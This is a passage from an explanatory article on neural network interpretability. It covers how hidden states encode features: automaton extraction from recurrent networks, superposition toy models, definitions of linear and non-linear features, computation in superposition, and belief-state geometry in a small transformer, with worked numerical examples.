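N2 classified all its training strings correctly, which a three-state automaton could also have done. Yet its automaton more than doubled in size on the finer grid, and the network had not settled into a finite automaton after 10,000 passes through the training data. N4 did settle into one, between one pass and the next, when its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004. Just before the change, the procedure produced automata with up to 2,564 states, and just after, it produced the four-state automaton that Tomita had found by exhaustive search. Two hidden layers with almost identical weights can therefore differ in whether their clusters are states. Blair and Pollack stress that these computations are evidence, not proof, because a still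 finer grid might give a different result.

N5's hidden states look like scattered points with no obvious clusters, but the finer grid yielded an automaton with seven states, only three more than the minimum. Visible clusters are therefore not necessary for a network to behave as an automaton, and Kolen's example shows that they are not sufficient either.

This method answers the objection about future behaviour and weakens the one about the observer's choice of lines. The rotating dot has no output, so the observer has to choose any line through its circle. A network's readout line is part of the network, and together with the recurrent weights it determines all the later divisions. Kolen's objection still applies to a line fitted by a probe, because that line is not part of the network.

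Larger studies suggest that clusters are a reasonable guide when the task needs only a finite automaton. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained 1,350 recurrent networks on such tasks and labelled every hidden state with the state that the correct automaton would be in. In well-trained networks, linear classifiers could separate the hidden states by these labels. Clustering methods without access to the labels also found meaningful groups in most cases. They note that linear separability does not imply well-defined clusters, so the clustering finding is the stronger result.

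The clusters often outnumber the states. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports extracted automata with 6, 5 and 7 states for three languages that need only 5, 4 and 5. Muškardin and colleagues built networks directly from known automata, and these networks form a separate cluster for each combination of a state and the symbol that led to it. An automaton with four states and two symbols can give eight clusters. The last symbol may well be linearly separable in such a network, even though the network needs only the state, because it responds to later input in the same way from every cluster that belongs to the same state. Wiles and Elman remark that trained networks also tend to keep such information about the path to a state "gratuitously".

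## Five features in two neurons

The networks so far needed to store only one or two quantities in a two-dimensional hidden state. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in a hidden state of the same size. They call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. Five directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so switching one feature on also changes the readouts of others. Whether a line separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it therefore depends on which features are on together.

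### The toy model

The input is a list of five numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

and training adjusts W and b so that the output reproduces the input. W has two rows and five columns. Column i is the direction of feature i, and the readout for feature i uses the same column.

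The hidden layer has no activation function, since ReLU acts only on the five outputs. The hidden state is therefore exactly the sum of the feature directions weighted by their strengths, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. As in the earlier networks without an activation function, we can rotate the hidden states without changing any output. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes that an activation function singles out, so the two hidden values here are neurons only in a looser sense.

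If all the features are usually on, the network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and drops the other three. A network without the output ReLU does this at any sparsity. With the ReLU, features begin to share dimensions as they become sparser. In a slightly larger network, Elhage and colleagues found that features first shared dimensions in opposite pairs, where one feature's direction is the negative of the other's, and then in other arrangements. For five equally important features in two dimensions, each on 5% of the time, the best solution arranged the feature directions in a regular pentagon.

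*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of sharing with an example in which two features share a single hidden value, h = x1 − x2. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readouts are correct if at most one feature is on. If both features are on, h is 0 and both readouts are wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower expected error when p is below one half.

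In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is on, at full strength, the readouts before ReLU are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features farther away. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero but leaves the interference of 0.31. Trained networks also learn a slight negative bias, which reduces this interference, and slightly longer directions to compensate for the bias.

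When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features much rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature at the origin. A feature at the origin has no effect on the hidden state, so no probe could recover it. Networks with two hidden dimensions were also hard to train. To get clean results, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each one several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. They say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

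A recurrent network has even less room for features, because it must also represent past inputs in the same plane. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2026) in which networks had to repeat each input after a delay. The two-dimensional solutions they analysed kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with longer delays.

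### One feature at a time, and two

Suppose each feature is either off or on at full strength, and the five feature directions are unit vectors 72° apart, with feature 1 along the horizontal axis. A hidden state's projection onto feature 1 is then its horizontal coordinate.

| Features on | Hidden state | Projection onto feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 |
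| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0.19 |
| 1 and 4 | (0.19, −0.59) | 0.19 |
| 2 and 5 | (0.62, 0) | 0.62 |

With at most one feature on, feature 1 is linearly separable. The projection onto its direction is 1 when it is on and at most 0.31 when it is off, so a vertical line at 0.65 separates the two cases with a margin of 0.35. By symmetry, the other four features are separable with the same margin.

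With pairs included, feature 1 is no longer separable. Features 2 and 5 together land at (0.62, 0), inside the triangle formed by feature 1 alone, 1 with 3, and 1 with 4, so no line can separate this "off" state from those three "on" states. Feature 1 remains inseparable even without the pair of 2 and 5, because the state for 1 and 3 lies inside the quadrilateral formed by features 2, 3, 4 and 5 on their own. Adding just the pair of 1 and 3 to the single-feature inputs is therefore enough to rule out a separating line.

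The network's readout also fails on these inputs. With features 2 and 5 on and no bias, it outputs 0.62 for feature 1 and only 0.19 for each of the features that are on. If strengths can vary, as they did in training, features 2 and 5 at full strength produce the same hidden state as feature 1 alone at strength 0.62, so no decoder could distinguish them. Even the result for one feature at a time depends on that feature being at full strength. Feature 1 at strength 0.2 has the hidden state (0.2, 0), which lies inside the triangle formed by the origin, feature 2 and feature 5.

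A researcher could easily miss the problem by sampling too few inputs. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in only about 2.3% of inputs. A random sample of 100 inputs has about a 65% chance of including no input where only features 1 and 3 are on and none where only features 1 and 4 are on. In a sample without these inputs, feature 1 would nearly always look separable. Over all inputs, the line at 0.65 classifies 99.5% correctly, although always answering "off" would score 95%. The line misses about one in ten of the inputs in which feature 1 is on.

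The geometry also depends on the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that in their networks, features that often occur together tend to have perpendicular directions, while features that rarely occur together tend to interfere. The combinations of features that a line misclassifies are therefore likely to have been rare in training, and a test set drawn from the same source will contain few of them.

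*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which features add up along fixed directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear map can recover them. The pentagon's features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible. The paper also argues that a probe with a perfect score on familiar combinations of features will fail on new ones. In one of its tests, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and 2 and 3 together, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. In the pentagon, a probe for feature 1 fitted to states with only one feature on would fail on this new combination, because it would classify the state for 1 and 3 as "feature 1 off".

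More neurons would help, but a linear readout needs many more than a nonlinear one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that to recover a million features, with 100 active at once, a nonlinear method would need about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model's hidden state has 4,096. These estimates are based on growth rates and leave out the constant factors, so the gap between them is more reliable than either number.

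### Three definitions of a linear feature

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions that help explain these different verdicts. Let f be a feature with value 0 or 1, a the hidden state, and r a set of readout weights, which may include a constant.

The weakest criterion for whether a feature is encoded is linear separability, which Hänni and colleagues also call weak linear representation. It sets no minimum gap between the "yes" and "no" states.

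A feature is linearly represented within error ε if some vector r satisfies |r·a − f| < ε for every input. The readout r·a is then within ε of 1 when the feature is on and within ε of 0 when it is off. If ε is at most one half, a threshold of 0.5 separates the inputs where the feature is on from those where it is off.

A set of features is represented up to a ReLU if the outputs ReLU(Ra), where R has one row for each feature, are close to the features' true values on average. The network of Elhage and colleagues represents its features in this sense. This definition allows the readout to discard negative interference and to make large errors on rare inputs.

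For the pentagon with features that are either off or fully on, the three definitions give different results.

| Inputs | Is feature 1 separable? | Smallest worst-case error of a linear readout | Average error after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one feature on | yes, margin 0.35 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Any combination, each feature on 5% of the time | no | 0.5 | about 0.02 |

The last column uses a readout that multiplies each projection by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45, so that a projection of 1 gives 1 and a projection of 0.31 gives 0. When all combinations are allowed, the average error stays small because two or more features are rarely on, but the worst-case error of a linear readout rises to 0.5. A readout that ignored the hidden state and always gave 0.5 would have the same worst-case error.

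Different probes can likewise give different scores for the same feature. For h = x1 − x2, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear regression has an R² of 0.5 for each feature, however sparse the features are. With p = 0.05, the ReLU readout has an R² of about 0.95, and a linear classifier that calls feature 1 "on" when h exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are on, in 0.25% of inputs. A low R² is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

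### Combining separable features

A further layer can easily combine features that are represented within a small error ε. Suppose one neuron in that layer adds the activations for two features. If ε is below one quarter, the sum is above 1.5 when both features are on and below 1.5 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 computes their AND. A threshold of 0.5 computes their OR.

The same two neurons can fail if the features are merely separable. Hänni and colleagues use a hidden layer whose states fill the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, with the features "x1 is positive" and "x2 is positive". Each feature is separable by one of the axes, but some states are arbitrarily close to that axis. The table compares two possible next layers.

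| State (x1, x2) | Both positive? | ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) | ReLU(x1 + 1), ReLU(x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | yes | (0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0) |
| (1, −0.1) | no | (1, 0) | (2, 1.1) |
| (−0.1, 1) | no | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | no | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) |

In the first layer, the "yes" state (0.1, 0.1) lies inside the triangle formed by the three "no" states, so no line separates it from them, and the AND is not linearly separable. Both features are only weakly on in the "yes" state, and one strong feature contributes more to any weighted sum than two weak ones.

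Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim, which Shi and colleagues repeat, that no ReLU layer of any width would make the AND separable in this example. That can't be right under their own definition, because two neurons are enough. In the second layer of the table, subtracting the second activation and 1 from the first activation gives the smaller of x1 and x2, which is positive exactly when both are positive. The same construction works for any two separable features over a finite set of inputs.

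Their argument does establish a limit on margins. A layer with fixed weights can increase the distance between two states only by a limited factor. The states (0.001, 0.5) and (−0.001, 0.5) are 0.002 apart but differ in their AND. If the layer and its readout stretch distances at most tenfold, the two outputs differ by at most 0.02. Closer pairs give smaller differences, so no layer can represent the AND within any error below one half over the whole square.

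A separating line for the AND therefore exists, but it has no margin, so the slightest noise can put a state on the wrong side. The high counts in the counting network had the same weakness. Small errors can also grow from layer to layer if a network combines features repeatedly. Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer between successive layers of logic gates in their constructions for deep networks.

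### Training a layer to compute many ANDs

The pentagon only stores features. To study how a layer can also compute new ones, Hänni and colleagues use a task they call universal AND. The inputs are m yes/no features, at most s of which are on at once, and a linear readout of one ReLU layer must give the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), for each pair, so 100 inputs need 4,950 neurons.

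Linear separability is too easy a standard for this task if the layer receives each input separately because, as in the XOR example, AND is already separable in the inputs. A linear readout of the inputs can come within 0.25 of every AND by halving the sum of the two inputs and subtracting 0.25. The ReLU layer is needed only to make the error smaller than 0.25, so the definition with ε is the useful one here.

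Hänni and colleagues prove that far fewer neurons than pairs can be enough. In their construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 from a small random subset of the inputs, a weight of 0 from the rest, and a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair reads out that pair. Other inputs sometimes activate these neurons, but sparsity makes this rare and averaging reduces its effect. For fixed s and ε, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, but that power can be large. Shi and colleagues point out that with a million inputs, the factor log⁸m (base 2) is about 25 billion, so the theorem gives no practical estimate of the width required.

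In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the task to see what they would learn. The standard setting had 100 inputs, three of them on, and a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a trained linear readout for every pair. Because pairs with both inputs off are far more common, Newgas weighted the loss so that the groups of pairs with zero, one and two inputs on counted equally. Training also used weight decay.

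The networks learned to compute the ANDs, but with a different circuit. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern in which inputs got which value. Every neuron responded to every input and contributed to every output. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on those two inputs. The table gives the activations for each class with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

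| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last columns, subtract the middle two and multiply the result by 4, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other inputs add noise to each activation, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over the many neurons in each class.

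Newgas offers two reasons why training preferred this circuit to the sparse construction. An approximate calculation gives a readout variance of order s²/d for the trained circuit, where d is the number of neurons, and s/(√d log²m) for the sparse one. The trained circuit is therefore more accurate if s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. This does little to explain the experiment, because s was 3 and √d/log²m is only about 1.5 for d = 1,000 neurons and m = 100 inputs, using natural logarithms. The formula for the sparse construction would also connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs at this size, so the circuit would not be sparse.

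The second reason, weight decay, seems more convincing. It penalises a few large weights more than many small ones, so it favours circuits that spread each computation over many neurons. The forum post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, which describes the same experiments, reports a result that also fits this explanation. Training did not find the solution with one neuron per pair even when the layer was wide enough for it.

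The trained circuit more closely resembles another result by Hänni and colleagues, who prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, normally distributed weights also makes every AND readable within a small error. Their readout gives a neuron a positive weight if its two input weights have the same sign, and a negative weight if they have opposite signs. Newgas's circuit has the same pattern of signs. When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the pattern was similar and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. So the random first layer already had most of what makes the ANDs readable, and learning the two values improved it.

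A probe that finds an AND in such a layer is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that AND. The readout could also produce any other function of the two inputs, including XOR. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may be why probes find XORs in language models. In Newgas's experiments, the output layer used the ANDs only because the task required all of them.

With 100 inputs, training began to find worse solutions once about ten were on at a time, particularly in layers with no more neurons than inputs. Some networks learned only to add the two inputs to each AND and scale the sum by roughly 0.4, which gives about 0.8 when both are on and 0.4 when one is. A threshold of 0.6 on that output still separates every AND perfectly.

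Training can find sparse codes on a related task. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which networks with 50 ReLU neurons had to compute ReLU for each of 100 sparse features. The first networks did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest, so they seemed to compute more functions than they had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the advantage disappeared when they removed an unintended mixing of features from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks on the task without mixing. With squared error as the loss, the networks again handled half the features and dropped the rest.

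When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raised errors to the fourth power instead, large errors counted for more, and the networks spread the error over all 100 features. Each feature now used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, much as in the sparse construction for ANDs. They tested this account by moving one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons of another. The largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts this as an example of computation in superposition. The evidence that the network uses its code is stronger here than in a probe for an AND, because the experimenters changed the activations and correctly predicted the effect on the output.

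## A feature that is used although no line separates it

Each feature in the pentagon had its own direction, and a line failed to separate it only because the directions overlapped. A variable can also determine the output without having a direction. The next layer applies ReLU to several weighted sums, so it can compute functions that no single weighted sum can.

### Two signs that agree

Suppose a hidden layer of two neurons produces four equally common clusters, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A ReLU layer can't output negative numbers, but a tanh layer with large weights gives almost exactly these states. The variable is "the signs of h1 and h2 agree". As in XOR, the two classes lie on opposite diagonals of a square, so no line separates them. The next layer has two ReLU neurons, and the output is half their sum:

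y = ½ [ReLU(h1 + h2) + ReLU(−h1 − h2)]

| Hidden state | Signs agree? | h1 + h2 | ReLU(h1 + h2) | ReLU(−h1 − h2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is correct at all four points. Along the direction h1 + h2, both "no" clusters lie at 0, between the "yes" clusters at −2 and 2. The two ReLU neurons together compute the distance from 0.

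The network uses this variable. Replacing (1, 1) with (1, −1) makes the signs differ, and the output falls from 1 to 0. But adding the same vector to both "yes" clusters can't switch the variable off for both, because h1 + h2 has to fall for (1, 1) and rise for (−1, −1). Adding (0, −2) to (1, 1) gives an output of 0, while adding it to (−1, −1) gives (−1, −3) and an output of 2.

As with XOR, the best line scores 75%, but the usual fitting methods don't find it. Both classes have the same average state, (0, 0), so linear regression has an R² of 0. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe for yes/no variables, gives both neurons a weight of zero for the same reason. If a logistic probe scores at chance, the class averages nearly coincide, but another line may still score higher.

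A linear probe succeeds if we give it the product h1h2 as an extra input, because the product is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they don't. At these four points (h1 + h2)² = 2 + 2h1h2, so the product carries the same information as the distance of h1 + h2 from 0.

### The country feature in the puzzle network

In 2026, BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* offered prizes for finding a feature of this kind in a trained network. A fixed sentence encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, from which a five-layer network predicts eight yes/no features: whether the text contains a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and whether its sentiment is positive. BlueDot told entrants that seven of these features were linear in the 64 activations after the second layer's ReLU and one was not. More than a hundred people submitted correct answers.

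The solvers fitted a linear probe and a small neural network to each feature. If only the neural network succeeds, the hidden state contains the feature in some non-linear form. Three solvers' published figures all suggest that "country" is such a feature. Two solvers report accuracy, and the third reports AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random "yes" text a higher score than a random "no" text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

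| How the solver scored the probes | Country, linear probe | Country, non-linear probe | Other seven features, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one probe per feature | 0.43 | 0.96 | above 0.97 |
| Accuracy, one linear layer for all eight features, average of ten runs | about 0.445 | 0.967 | about 0.97 to 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.487 | 0.987 | at least 0.995 |

The layer must contain the feature in some form, and the later layers must use it, because the network predicts "country" with about 96% accuracy and its later layers receive only these 64 activations. Linear probes worked in the neighbouring layers, scoring 0.99 one layer earlier and 0.96 one layer later. A researcher who probed only the middle layer might have concluded that the network had lost the feature.

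One possible explanation was that "country" was a combination of two other labels, such as "food or person". A solver compared it with the AND, OR and XOR of all 21 pairs of the other features, and the best of the 63 combinations matched it only 51.2% of the time. In that solver's 1,500 texts, each of the four combinations of "country" and "food" occurred between 365 and 386 times, so neither label predicted the other.

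Texts that mention a country lie in the middle of the direction that separates texts with food from texts without it. Texts that mention no country lie on both sides, with food on one side and without it on the other. Mentioning a country therefore moves the hidden state in opposite directions for texts with and without food, and the two movements cancel in the averages. The exact example has the same arrangement, with the "yes" class in the middle.

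One solver projected the hidden states onto the axis along which "country" varies when "food" is held fixed, then multiplied the result by +1 or −1 according to "food". Giving a linear probe this product raised its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. The non-linear probe reached 0.96, so the product captures most of the encoding but perhaps not all of it.

One solver calls the code an XOR with food, while another rejects XOR and describes a distance from the centre. They mean different XORs. The second solver rejects an XOR between labels, while the first describes one between "country" and "food" as they determine a text's position. Multiplying a position by its own sign gives its distance from zero, so the product and the distance describe the same thing. The accounts also differ on whether the code occupies one dimension or two. A probe restricted to one dimension reached an accuracy of 0.947,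 and allowing a second dimension raised it only to 0.973.

If the three groups along the food direction didn't overlap, a line that separated one outer group from the other two would classify about 75% of the texts correctly. The score of 0.43 therefore depends on the fitting method as well as the geometry. The puzzle also isn't evidence of how common such features are, because BlueDot wanted a network that contained one.

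### Days and months on a circle

Language models trained on ordinary text also have features that a single direction can't represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features of two or more dimensions that can't be split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude together would not count if they varied independently, because each could be a separate feature. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors with similar directions and examined the space each group spanned. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months of the year around another.

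A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around, because moving two days forward is two sevenths of a turn from any starting day. On a straight line, Sunday would be at the opposite end from Monday. If the days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle and numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear regression predicts the number with an R² of only 0.66.

A line can still separate each day from the other six, with a margin of about 0.19 on a circle of radius 1. Of the 128 ways of labelling the seven points, 44 are linearly separable, including every unbroken run of days, such as the weekend. Monday, Wednesday and Friday together are not separable from the other four. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the idea that every feature has one direction, but a linear probe can still identify the day. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense that they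 lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that they need more than one dimension.

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. Having the circles therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with them.

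In Mistral and Llama, the experimenters moved the hidden state for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did. They also placed states at other points inside and outside Mistral's circle. The answers followed the angle, which is good evidence that the model uses the two dimensions together.

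The effect disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, by which point the model had copied the day to the position of the last word. Because the experiment averaged out the rest of the state, it shows that the circle is sufficient to change the answer, but not whether the model normally has other ways of reaching it.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

A small recurrent network can store several items along the same directions, each at a different magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The networks were gated recurrent units, in which trained gates control how much of the hidden state each new item replaces. While repeating the sequence, each network took its last output symbol as its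 next input.

In an invented example of such a code, two neurons represent the symbol A as the vector (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), and store a sequence as the first symbol's vector plus half the second's.

| Sequence | Hidden state | h1 − h2 | State after subtracting the first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| BA | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
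| BB | (0, 1.5) | −1.5 | (0, 0.5) |

The line h1 = h2 separates sequences that start with A from those that start with B. No line separates them by their second symbol, because the four states lie on one line and the second symbol alternates along it. Once the network has output the first symbol and subtracted its vector, the same line separates the resulting states by their second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one symbol to reach the next.

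Before turning to this hypothesis, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, and then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. For each hypothesis, they trained an intervention meant to change the stored sequence, let the network continue, and checked whether it output the changed sequence. The magnitude intervention replaces a symbol by adding the new symbol's learned vector minus the old symbol's, scaled according to the position.

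| Hidden neurons | Accuracy on the task | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the magnitude intervention works. When the experimenters stopped it from learning how the scale depends on position, its accuracy fell to 21%, so most of its success depends on that scaling. The networks probably use a magnitude code because 64 dimensions are too few to give each of the 270 combinations of thirty symbols and nine positions its own perpendicular direction. The magnitude code needs only 30 directions.

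In the widest network, shown in the last rows of the table, intervening on the subspaces for each position works perfectly, but the magnitude intervention also works 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates in wide networks also close in sequence, so scaling imitates them closely enough. Success with one intervention therefore doesn't show that the network stores the sequence in the corresponding form. The evidence for the magnitude code is stronger in small networks because the linear alternatives failed there.

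Whether to call the code non-linear depends on the definition. In the invented example, the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each symbol in each position, which fits Elhage and colleagues' formula. Barin-Pacela and colleagues would call the symbols linearly represented but not linearly accessible. Csordás and colleagues call the code non-linear because the vectors for one symbol in different positions point in the same direction, so no position has its own subspace.

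A non-linear probe may also fail to find such a code. In the networks with 64 neurons, a linear probe and a small neural network both failed to recover the whole sequence in one step. Probes succeeded when they recovered one symbol at a time and used each to find the next. The code suits reading a sequence in a fixed order, but it would be a poor way to store items that a network needs in any order.

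### Can a flexible probe compute the variable itself?

Arguments for non-linear features often begin with a probe that is itself a neural network, and such a probe may be doing the computation that researchers attribute to the network under study. Suppose the four clusters at (±1, ±1) feed a different next layer, which outputs h1 and does not use h2. A probe with two ReLU neurons still classifies perfectly whether h1 and h2 have the same sign, but the probe computes this itself, since nothing in the network does.

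One family of replies limits the probe. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions, including Hewitt and Liang's control task. Pimentel and colleagues instead measured how accuracy rises with the probe's complexity, and Voita and Titov trained probes by description length, which measures the effort of extracting the labels as well as the probe's errors. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the debate never produced an agreed rule for how complex a probe may be. A linear probe, the only kind allowed under the strictest limit, would have missed "country" in the puzzle network.

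Another way to test whether a network uses a feature is to intervene on it, since a probe that does its own computation shouldn't be able to change the network's output. This test works only if the intervention is limited, as the probe must be. In the network that outputs h1, each state can be described by a = h1h2 and h2 without losing information, because h1 = a × h2 at all four points. Changing a from 1 to −1 at the state (1, 1) while holding h2 fixed gives (−1, 1) in the original coordinates, so the output changes from 1 to −1. The same change would occur if the network first computed whether the signs agree and then combined the result with h2. Every such intervention gives the output predicted for that computation, although the next layer uses only h1.

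The false result depends on what the new coordinates hold fixed. Flipping h2 while leaving h1 alone changes whether their signs agree, but it doesn't change the output. Allowing only linear coordinates would block the false result, but it would also reject the original network, which does use the agreement of the signs.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this problem arises more generally. If every input has its own hidden state at each layer, every output is reachable from each layer, and a few other conditions hold, then for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some invertible change of coordinates makes the network pass the intervention test for that algorithm. If this map is unrestricted, it can rearrange the hidden states like a lookup table. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but their experiments suggest that this is often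 possible.

In one experiment, Pythia language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm under test has an internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interventions on this variable were 100% accurate in models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also worked, though less accurately, in small trained models that had never learned it. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters. That accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. The linear test distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, and the most flexible test did not.

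These results are a reason to check how flexible each earlier test was. In the puzzle network, one solver took the direction a linear probe had learned for "food" and squared the hidden state's projection onto it. The square alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.987 for the neural network probe. The direction was fitted to the "food" label and squaring adds no fitted parameters, so this probe is very unlikely to have memorised which texts mention countries.

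The circular probe for days used ten fitted weights to map five principal components to two coordinates, but there are only seven days. Even if each day formed a tight cluster at a random place in the space of those components, such a probe would explain on average about five sixths of the variance in the circle's coordinates, so the fit is weak evidence of a circle. The plane from the sparse autoencoder is better evidence, because the method chose it without using the order of the days. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in that plane had somewhat less effect than those with the fitted probe, shifting the difference between the two answers' scores to −2.01 rather than −2.58. At layer 6, interventions in the same plane gave −2.32, while those with the probe fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03.

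For the recurrent networks with 64 neurons, the magnitude intervention has about 2,200 fitted parameters. The unsuccessful linear interventions fit a rotation with 2,016 free parameters and also learned which dimensions to assign to each position or pair. Extra flexibility is therefore unlikely to explain why the magnitude intervention was 87% accurate and these linear interventions were at most 1% accurate.

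## A small transformer tested by intervention

A transformer is the kind of network used in most language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or, here, single letters) and keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

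If the training data come from a simple known process, researchers can calculate the ideal prediction for every input. They can then edit a variable in the hidden state and check whether the output changes by the right amount.

### A belief as a point in a triangle

One such process, Mess3, has three states that an observer can't see, one for each of the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 or one of the other two letters, with probability 0.075 each.

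The best an observer can do is keep a belief, a list of probabilities for the three states. After each new letter, the observer adjusts the probabilities for a possible move between states, then multiplies each one by that state's chance of emitting the letter and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Letters so far | Belief in the A, B and C states | Ideal probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
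| none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.67 |
| AA | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.76 |
| AB | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.35 |
| BA | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 | 0.50 |

Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. AB and BA lead to different points because the latest letter counts for more. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the points for all possible strings form a fractal.

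In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter. They fitted a linear regression from the final residual stream to the belief, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the strings and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which string, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

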